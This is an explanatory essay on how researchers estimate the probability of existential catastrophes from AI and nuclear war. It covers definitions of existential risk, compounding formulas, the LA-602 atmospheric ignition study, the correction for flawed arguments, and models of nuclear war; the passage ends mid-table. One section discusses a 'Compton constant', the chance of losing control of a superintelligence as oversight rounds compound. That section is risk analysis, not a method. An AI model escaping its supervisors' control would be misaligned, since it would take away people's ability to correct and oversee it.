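# Probability estimates for infinite-impact catastrophes from AI and nuclear war

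## What the estimates measure and how a small probability is calculated

Most risk analysts call a disaster from which humanity would never recover "existential"; a 2015 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, called it an "infinite impact". Human extinction is the clearest example. Nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) might each cause such a disaster, and since the 1990s philosophers, physicists, engineers and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely that is, with no past cases to count.

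Aird (2020) gathered several dozen published estimates into a database. Those for AI run from 0.05% to 50%, a factor of a thousand (leaving aside one range that starts at zero). Those for nuclear war run from 0.005% to 6%, a factor of 1,200. These gaps partly reflect how little anyone knows, but they also arise because the people who gave these numbers were often answering different questions.

The highest AI estimate, 50%, came from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who did not specify a time period. The lowest, 0.05%, came from James Fodor, a critic of the higher estimates. It covers the next 100 years and only misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its designers did not intend, so it excludes deliberate misuse and rivalry between powerful AI systems. For nuclear war, the 0.005% is the 2015 report's probability of an infinite impact within a century. The 6% is the top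 of a range for how much the risk of nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential, not a probability of extinction or collapse, and the period it covers may be 100 or 200 years. Aird calculated it by multiplying two numbers from an article on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and warned that he might have misread them.

If we count only estimates of extinction or something close to it over roughly a century, both gaps shrink to a factor of about 200, which is still large. The AI estimates range from 0.05% to 10%, and the highest is from the philosopher Toby Ord. The nuclear war estimates range from 0.005% to 1%, where the upper figure is the median answer in a survey at a 2008 conference.

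Unstated conditions also make estimates hard to compare. In a 2014 interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at one in three, then at 50% for a truly superintelligent system and 40% for AI in general. All three figures seem to be conditional on somebody building the AI, so they are not comparable with estimates that include the chance that nobody does.

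Some people did not mean their number as a forecast. Fodor published his mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord, and said he did not think anyone had enough information for sensible figures. Rowe and Beard (2018) give a better-known example in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. One of the most cited extinction probabilities in the literature comes from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change. Stern chose it to arrive at the highest discount rate (the rate at which an economist marks down future benefits) he thought defensible, so Aird left it out of the database. Agreement between figures is also somewhat suspect, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers.

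### Which outcomes count

A global catastrophe is very severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. There is no agreed cut-off, but David Manheim used a threshold of one billion deaths when he questioned infectious-disease experts about natural pandemics. Civilization collapse is a drastic, global and long-lasting fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two problems with defining extinction as the end of *Homo sapiens*. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the worry must be about *premature* extinction. And if *Homo sapiens* gave way to successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, the end of the species need not be a loss. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction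 of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The question of successors matters for AI in a way it does not for nuclear war. Two people may both expect machines to replace humanity and still disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe, because only one of them thinks the machines would have lives worth living.

"Existential catastrophe" is the broadest of the terms that imply permanence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard wording in 2002, an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also treats it as a loss of potential and groups the possible outcomes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

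Three invented cases show where the definitions part company.

| Case | Global catastrophe | Civilization collapse | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild | Yes | Only if institutions also fall apart for a long time | No | No |
| A world dictatorship takes power and never loses it | Yes, unless the cut-off counts deaths | No | No | Yes |
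| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the top row. It argues that Bostrom set the bar needlessly high, so that unprecedented planetary violence falls into a lesser category because some people survive it. Even if the category is useful, the objection has a practical point, because a tiny probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is compatible with a large probability of a war that kills billions.

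The middle row hides a difficulty in the word "permanent". People living under a new world dictatorship could not know that it would last for ever, and the survivors of a war could not know whether their descendants would rebuild. If "existential catastrophe" means an event that really does destroy most of the future's value, nobody can apply the label until long afterwards. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition in terms of expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Write E[V] for the expected value of the future, and let α be some large fraction. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

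E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given immediate, painless extinction]).

In words, the event costs at least a fraction α of what sudden extinction would cost. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose extinction would cost 100 units, and a war leaves an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of a future worth nothing. The expected loss is 20 units, and the war does not qualify. If the chance of recovery were only 30%, the loss would be 70 units, and the war would qualify at α = 50% but not at 90%. (There is a wrinkle about "given C". Learning that a dictatorship is unshakeable would also slash everyone's expectations, yet the learning is not the catastrophe. Greaves's preferred version counts only what C causes and ignores what C is merely evidence for.)

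Few published estimates go into this much detail, but all of them need a threshold of some kind. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) explains in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the probability in question is the chance that some event exceeds whatever minimum severity an analyst picks. The analyst therefore needs some idea of how bad an event such as a nuclear war would be, as well as the chance that it happens.

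### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Probability has two standard interpretations. In the frequentist interpretation, the probability of an event is the share of cases in which it happens over a long run of repetitions. This fits roulette spins, and approximately fits house fires. In the Bayesian interpretation, a probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, their degree of belief before looking at the evidence, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each new piece of evidence should change it.

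Human extinction has never happened, so it has no frequency to measure. However dangerous the past had been, people looking back would find no human extinction in the record, because their species must have survived for them to look. Researchers call this gap in the record the anthropic shadow. Any probability of extinction is therefore a degree of belief, even if it is partly based on the frequencies of lesser events.

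Frequencies are also hard to estimate for lesser events. Rowe and Beard borrow an example from the risk modeller Gordon Woo, in which a disaster has a true probability of 0.4% a year and the records cover 100 years. The chance that those records contain no such disaster is 0.996^100, or about 67%, so the most likely result of counting is an estimate of zero. Regularity in a short record can also mislead. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield in California between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart, so the next was expected in 1988, but it came in 2004. Woo's remedy is to count near misses, but someone has to decide how near a miss must be, which reintroduces subjective judgment.

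Because there is so little evidence to revise the prior, it largely determines the estimate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published claims about existential hazards, makes this point about the "doomsday argument", which produces a number from almost no evidence. The astrophysicist Richard Gott's version assumes that the present is a random moment in humanity's total span. There is then a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it. Since humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, that means a 2.5% chance of lasting less than about another 5,100 years. Another author used the same kind of argument to get a 20% chance of not surviving the next century. Beard, Rowe and Fox rate such arguments very low on everything except ease of use, but allow that they might help somebody choose a prior.

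In this literature, "1%" is an estimator's degree of belief given the evidence. Nobody can check it by counting how often the catastrophe happens across a hundred Earths. The number still isn't arbitrary, because degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability and estimators can be asked for their reasons.

### Two formulas

Most of the reasoning comes down to two pieces of arithmetic. The first is a chain of conditional probabilities, where a conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened:

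P(infinite impact) = P(event) × P(threshold given event) × P(no recovery given threshold).

The "threshold" is a level of damage that could set off a collapse. In a hypothetical example, if a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in some period, a war has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, and the world then has a 10% chance of never recovering, the product is 0.1%. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Civilization may be far more likely to fail after a devastating war than in general, so using the general probability could make the product much too small. The formula covers only one route to the outcome, so an analyst who sees several must calculate the probability of each and combine them.

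A chain of multiplied probabilities is easy to follow, but its result is very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose an analyst can only place each of three factors between 3% and 30%. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.0027% and multiplying the high ends gives 2.7%, a thousandfold range about as wide as the gaps between estimates in Aird's database. Beard and colleagues warn that this procedure overstates the uncertainty, since all three factors would have to be at the same extreme at once. They are right if the errors are independent. On the standard assumption that the errors are also bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the three tenfold ranges combine into a range of about 54-fold. But if the analyst's pessimism or optimism affects all three guesses, the errors are not independent and much of the wider range returns.

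The worst example in the review involves only two probabilities. To estimate the risk that laboratory work on enhanced influenza would start a global pandemic, two groups of researchers multiplied the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection by the chance that containment then fails. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. They used the same model but disagreed about its inputs, including how far old accident records still apply under modern safety standards.

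When several experts estimate a chain of probabilities, the result can also depend on whether their answers are combined before or after multiplying. For example, three experts might estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI and the chance that it then destroys humanity. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But the experts' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. Both methods seem reasonable, but the first gives nearly three times the probability of the second.

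The second formula turns a yearly probability into one for a century. If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. So

P(at least one disaster in a century) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

| Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 9.5% |
| 1% | about 63% |

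Multiplying the annual probability by 100 gives nearly the same result when that probability is small, but too high a result when it is larger. For example, it would wrongly turn 1% a year into certainty over a century.

Converting estimates to a per-century rate can reverse a comparison. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over five centuries at 30% or perhaps a little more, which looks worse than the 19% by 2100 that respondents at the 2008 conference gave. Aird's conversion gives about 7% per century for Leslie and about 20% for the conference. Annual and century figures can also look alike. A 2018 model by the engineer David Denkenberger put the expected loss of humanity's future from full-scale nuclear war at 0.29% per year, which compounds to roughly 25% over a century. An article by 80,000 Hours put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war at 0.3% or more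 over a century.

One analysis of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia gave a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. If those rates held for a century, the probability of at least one such war in that time would range from 0.1% to 99.9%. Rowe and Beard expect some policymakers to dismiss such a wide range, but argue that it should worry them because the evidence cannot rule out 7% a year.

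These calculations assume that *p* stays the same and that each year is independent of the last. Those assumptions are doubtful for nuclear war, where the danger is presumably concentrated in crises, and more doubtful for AI, where it may depend on systems that do not exist yet. The order of the steps also matters. Suppose war has a 1% chance each year and each war has a 1% chance of being terminal. Multiplying the two probabilities first gives 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century. Converting the annual chance of war to a century first gives a 63% chance of at least one war, and multiplying that by 1% gives only 0.63%. The second result is lower because it leaves out the risk from any war after the first.

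### Where the inputs come from

Researchers estimate the probability of catastrophes from AI and nuclear war in five main ways. In a physical calculation, scientists use known laws of nature to work out whether a process could happen at all. With a base rate, an analyst counts how often something has happened in a chosen set of past cases and assumes the rate will stay the same. In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, multiplying their probabilities where several must happen together and roughly adding them where any one would be enough. In an argued chain, the author splits a scenario into premises and defends a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. In expert elicitation, a researcher asks people who know the subject for their estimates, using anything from a conference questionnaire to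 several anonymous rounds in which the experts see each other's reasons and revise their answers.

Beard and colleagues divide the field more finely, into ten methods. They don't list physical calculation separately, and they group studies of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth with extrapolation from data. They score each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness. Simple extrapolations and toy chains score low on everything but accessibility. Fault trees do better on rigour and usefulness but poorly on uncertainty, partly because they cope badly with failures that share a cause. An individual's opinion gets the lowest possible mark for handling uncertainty and a high one for accessibility. Structured elicitation, which uses repeated rounds and stated reasons, scores well on rigour but is hard to run. The scores are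 the reviewers' own informal judgements, but they fit a pattern that Baum's reply points out, which is that the methods that give better results are harder to use, so it is not surprising that weak estimates are common.

An earlier review, Tonn and Stiefel (2013), held that no existing estimate of extinction risk used a sufficiently rigorous method. By the later review, methods had improved for some hazards, but 45% of its sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Estimates for nuclear war could also draw on near misses and at least one quantified fault tree.

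## The atmospheric ignition study and the chance that a calculation is wrong

The clearest example of a physical calculation in this literature is LA-602, a study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

The worry was about nuclear fusion, not ordinary fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can overcome their electrical repulsion, form different nuclei and release energy. If a bomb heated some air enough to start this reaction, and the energy released heated the neighbouring air enough to continue it, the reaction might spread around the planet.

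The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of atmospheric ignition at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Robert Oppenheimer then went to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and that the two concluded they would need experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, later head of the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and he said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on the end of the world by the time of the first nuclear test, Trinity,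 on 16 July 1945. At that point, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the report LA-602 for Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Popular accounts often get this date wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), for example, puts the report some six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, though it is unclear whether they used the same argument, so LA-602 is at best a guide to the reasoning that reassured people in 1945. Bethe (1946) had also answered the question in print before LA-602, in a March 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that noted "much public discussion" of the danger. LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s (Nautilus gives 1973 and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979).

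### What LA-602 calculated

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses.

They first estimated the energy that fusion would release. The greatest concern was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, because the other main constituents of air are much more stable. Where they lacked data, they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from the most productive outcome, although many collisions would release less. They also had no measurement of the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, which determines how often collisions lead to fusion. They used the geometric size of the nucleus instead, which assumes that every collision that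 makes contact causes a reaction. A second version of the calculation accounted for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which slower nuclei rarely overcome.

The next part of the calculation covered energy losses. The products of each fusion reaction collide with nearby nuclei and heat them, and some of that heat passes to the electrons. Fast electrons emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes from the hot region without heating the air next to it.

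The authors divided energy losses by energy gains to get a "safety factor". A value below 1 would mean the atmosphere could burn. They found values above 1 at every temperature, even with their exaggerated assumptions, but they were uneasy that the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Near 10 MeV, a temperature of roughly a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about twice the gains.

To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a large region of air to that temperature, or the reaction products would fly out before giving up their energy. The authors' figures imply that heating a sphere of air nearly 60 metres in radius would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. They thought at most about 1% of it would. A hydrogen bomb might waste less, but they found that in a large enough fireball, hot electrons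 would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction after it had spread a few hundred metres.

LA-602 nevertheless ends by allowing a "distant" possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through earth shock and radioactive contamination. LA-602 calls further work "highly desirable" because its argument is complex and has no satisfactory experimental basis.

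Later work supported LA-602's conclusion. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections (for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were needed). The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that explosions heat air to only a few million degrees, less than one ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the safety margin was smallest. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did a new analysis and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation.

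The original analysis, LA-602, omitted the reaction in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the air. The reaction posed no risk of ignition, but its omission shows that even a careful list of reactions can easily be incomplete.

### Compton's "three in a million"

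LA-602 contains a ratio of energies but no probability. The number usually quoted with the story is Compton's. It became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for *The American Weekly*, and later writers disagree about its size and meaning.

According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton told Buck that he had approved the test after calculating the odds at "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus, drawing on the same interview, instead reports that Compton decided the project should go ahead only if the calculated risk was below three in one million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, gives Compton's estimate as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in a hundred thousand, and calls the story apocryphal. The largest of these figures is 90 times the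 smallest.

The difference in meaning matters more, because a ceiling is a decision about how much risk to accept, and Compton could have chosen one without calculating anything. A ceiling of three in a million would not have been especially cautious. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. According to Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire*, Bethe later denied that there had ever been even a one-in-three-million chance.

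An energy balance like LA-602's also could not have produced such odds on its own, because it shows only whether the reaction can spread and by what margin. To turn that margin into a probability, somebody has to judge how likely it is that the inputs or the reasoning are wrong by enough to erase it.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make that judgement explicit. When a scientist calculates the probability of a disaster, they point out, the result is really the probability of the disaster *given that the scientist's argument is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The rules of probability then give

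P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the calculated risk, scaled down slightly. The second covers argument failure, the possibility that the model or reasoning behind the estimate is wrong.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand. The two terms are

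- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
- argument unsound: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The second term accounts for 99.9% of it, so if the catastrophe happened, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report. The correction hardly matters for larger risks. With the same two guesses, a calculated risk of 10% would become 9.99%.

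One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that a calculation is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but physics may well have a lower error rate than medicine.

Their main test case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far higher than the risk it was supposed to bound. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly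 on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), would cause a black-hole disaster. A calculated probability that small adds essentially nothing to the overall risk estimate, which then depends on how sure anyone can be of the physics.

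Ord and colleagues sort failures by where they occur. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when one piece of software for a Mars spacecraft used imperial units and another expected metric. Or the model may leave out something important, even if the theory and arithmetic are sound.

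Their example of a model failure is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. Its designers, at Los Alamos, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

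The Bravo designers were experts in a mature science who knew the stakes, and they were wrong by a factor of two to four because they left out a reaction. An error of that size in LA-602's energy gains could have eliminated its safety margin at 10 MeV. It would not have mattered at the temperatures that bombs produce, and LA-602 had already inflated the gains to allow for surprises. The Bravo designers wanted an accurate prediction, so they made no such allowance.

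### Can a guess overrule a calculation?

Nobody can measure either number in the second term. In the example above, raising both guesses to one in a hundred makes the total one in ten thousand. Lowering them to one in ten thousand and one in a million brings it back close to the report's one in a billion. These totals differ by a factor of about 90,000, though the scientific calculation is the same in both. A critic could fairly object that the formula lets a guess outweigh any calculation, however good.

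Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are out of reach, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how people should treat a very small probability. They also use the formula to calculate how unlikely disaster would have to be, given a flawed safety argument, for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, so the calculation gives defenders of the experiment a specific claim to support.

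The second term can also shrink when two independent arguments rule out the same disaster, because both have to fail before the danger returns. The LHC's safety case used three arguments. The first was that black holes should evaporate. The second was that any that did not evaporate should keep an electric charge, so we would already have seen the effects of dangerous ones made naturally by cosmic rays. The third was that stable, neutral black holes should either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The later measurements of nitrogen fusion also reduced the second term for LA-602 by replacing an assumption with data.

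Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible mechanism, they say, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, but someone still has to decide which mechanisms are plausible. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

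The formula is a good reason to doubt a calculated probability of one in a billion, but a much weaker reason to believe that the probability is one in a million, because that number depends entirely on the guesses put into the formula.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 Tegmark, who helped find the gap in the collider argument, applied Compton's question to AI by proposing that developers calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, before they build one. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues call this probability the "Compton constant". They suggest estimating it from how often weaker AI systems successfully supervise stronger ones, once researchers can test this in realistic settings.

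They also note that the risk may recur with each new round of supervision and so compound, as a yearly risk does over a century. If every round carries an independent 10% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control drops below half by the seventh round. At the paper's version of Compton's figure, that drop would take about 23,000 rounds.

Experts disagree about which of those worlds is closer to the real one. Engels and colleagues report that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considers loss of control the default outcome, that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the probability at 10–20%, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible.

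LA-602 could list the relevant nuclear reactions, cap the energy from each one and use a well-understood law for the radiation losses. When a value was unknown, it could exaggerate that value in the direction known to be dangerous. AI developers have no comparable theory that sets an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do, or describes how it would behave towards its supervisors. Tests on existing systems can supply data, but applying the results to much more capable systems means assuming that they carry over. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their test settings are simplified, and that successive rounds of supervision may depend on each other in ways that compound errors. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) warns of broader limits to the analogy, since companies may develop technologies like AI without a world war to drive them, and these technologies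 are not weapons.

Estimating probabilities can still be useful without a settled theory. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It argues that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice.

A very low answer would deserve the most suspicion. Suppose a developer calculated a Compton constant of three in a million, but an outsider saw a 1% chance that the argument was flawed and a 10% chance of losing control if it was. The outsider's estimate would be about one in a thousand, more than 300 times the developer's. A 1% chance of error seems low for a first attempt at such a calculation.

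## Estimating the chance of nuclear war

Most estimates of the chance that nuclear war will end civilization begin with the chance of a nuclear war in a given year. The crudest method is to count the years without one. No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons in the 81 years since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

Dividing zero wars by 81 years gives a rate of zero, which is not a useful forecast. Laplace's rule avoids this. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This follows from Bayes' theorem if one starts by treating every yearly probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With no wars in 81 years, the rule gives a 1/83 chance, or about 1.2%, of one in the next year.

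There are two ways to extend that figure to a century, and they disagree. Holding the probability at 1/83 every year gives 1 − (82/83)^100, or about 70%. But the estimator doesn't know that the true probability is 1/83. That is an average over many possible values, and each further year of peace would be evidence for the lower ones. After one more quiet year the rule gives 1/84, then 1/85, and so on down to 1/182 in the hundredth year. The chance of getting through all hundred is

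82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 100/182, or about 55%, for at least one war.

A simpler case shows why uncertainty about the yearly probability lowers the estimate for a century. Suppose the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.2% or 2.2%, for an average of 1.2%. Over a century, the low rate gives an 18% chance of nuclear war and the high rate gives 89%, which average about 54%. A known rate of 1.2% gives 70%. The average is lower because a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how much the high rate can raise it.

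Laplace's rule therefore implies a 55% chance of nuclear war over the century, but the choice of prior matters just as much. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0% and 100%. With the same 81 years of data, it yields 0.6% for the next year and about 33% for the century. The record is stronger evidence against high rates than for any particular low rate. If the annual chance had been 3.7% or more, the probability of seeing no war would have been under 5%, but annual chances of 0.1% and 0.01% both fit the record well.

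All these figures treat every year alike. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it faced no risk of nuclear retaliation. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, argues in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) that deterrence in the present sense began only around 1960, once arsenals were large enough. Starting the count then would give 1/68. Laplace's rule also ignores what happens within a year, so 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, counts the same as 1996. Hellman grants that a single month of 1962 may account for more than a tenth of all the risk so far. He still uses an average rate because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

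Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, reject the historical frequency as a guide. They count the Second World War as one nuclear war in 72 years, but point out that it began before nuclear weapons existed and ended while only one country had them. They recommend modelling the steps that lead to nuclear war, because the early steps have happened often enough to provide some data.

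### From a crisis to a war

Hellman published the first of these models in 2008. It covers one route, a confrontation between the United States and Russia over Cuba, and has four steps:

rate of full-scale war = rate of initiating events × P(crisis given event) × P(nuclear use given crisis) × P(full-scale war given nuclear use).

Hellman found three initiating events in 50 years. The United States placed missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan threatened a new naval blockade of Cuba. Later, American missile defences in Eastern Europe angered Russia and, in Hellman's view, nearly caused another crisis. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6% a year. One of the three became a crisis, so multiplying by one third gives a 2% chance of a crisis each year.

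Hellman took these two inputs from history, but their product, the first half of the model, reflects only one crisis in 50 years. Baum and colleagues object that a slightly different history could have produced no initiating events, or five, but the number of events cancels out of the product, since 3/50 × 1/3 and 5/50 × 1/5 both equal 1/50. A standard 95% confidence interval for a rate estimated from a single event in 50 years runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

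The other two inputs are judgements, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon while the other side could retaliate. To estimate the chance that a crisis like 1962's leads to nuclear use, Hellman drew on the recollections of people involved in that crisis. President Kennedy had put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman settled on 10% to 50%. He discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they hadn't known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and hadn't taken enough account of the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. He used the same range for the chance that first use leads to full-scale war.

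Multiplying the estimates for each step gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or roughly 2% to 39% over a century. If Hellman had kept Bundy's 1% as the low end of the third step, the bottom of the range would fall to 0.002% a year. But Kennedy may have meant full-scale war, in which case the fourth step is redundant and the range becomes 0.2% to 1% a year.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war except a crisis like Cuba's, and he compares the risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. Leaving out the other routes does lower the total, but two of the inputs are guesses that could be too high, so the result may not be a true lower bound. His own estimate for all routes together is about 1% a year. Hellman (2022) put the chance of a crisis like 1962's ending in full-scale war at more than 10%, reasoning that humanity would be unlikely to survive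 ten of them. With one such crisis every 50 years, the chance of war is more than 0.2% a year.

### False alarms

In Hellman's model, a crisis escalates until somebody uses a nuclear weapon. A war could also start because a leader wrongly believes that the other side has already attacked. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a fault tree to estimate the yearly chance of such a war between the United States and Russia.

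Barrett and colleagues based their model of inadvertent nuclear war on the American warning procedure, which has three levels. When a satellite or radar detects something that might be a missile, operators hold a first conference to find out what it is. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a higher conference. If their confidence stays high, a third conference brings in the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch before the apparent attack arrives. An inadvertent war requires a false alarm to pass every level and a leader to order a launch. During a crisis the standard of evidence drops, and a signal from one sensor that nobody can explain in time may be enough. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works roughly the same way. They also included a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other,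 but it contributed little to the total.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Second-level alarms | None or two a year | The same records |
| Chance of a US–Russia crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Time to decide about an apparent submarine attack | 0 to 5.5 minutes | Earlier analysts' estimates |
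| Chance that a leader launches on a third-level alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One alarm, in Russia in 1995 |
| Chance that a leader launches on such an alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100% | No cases |

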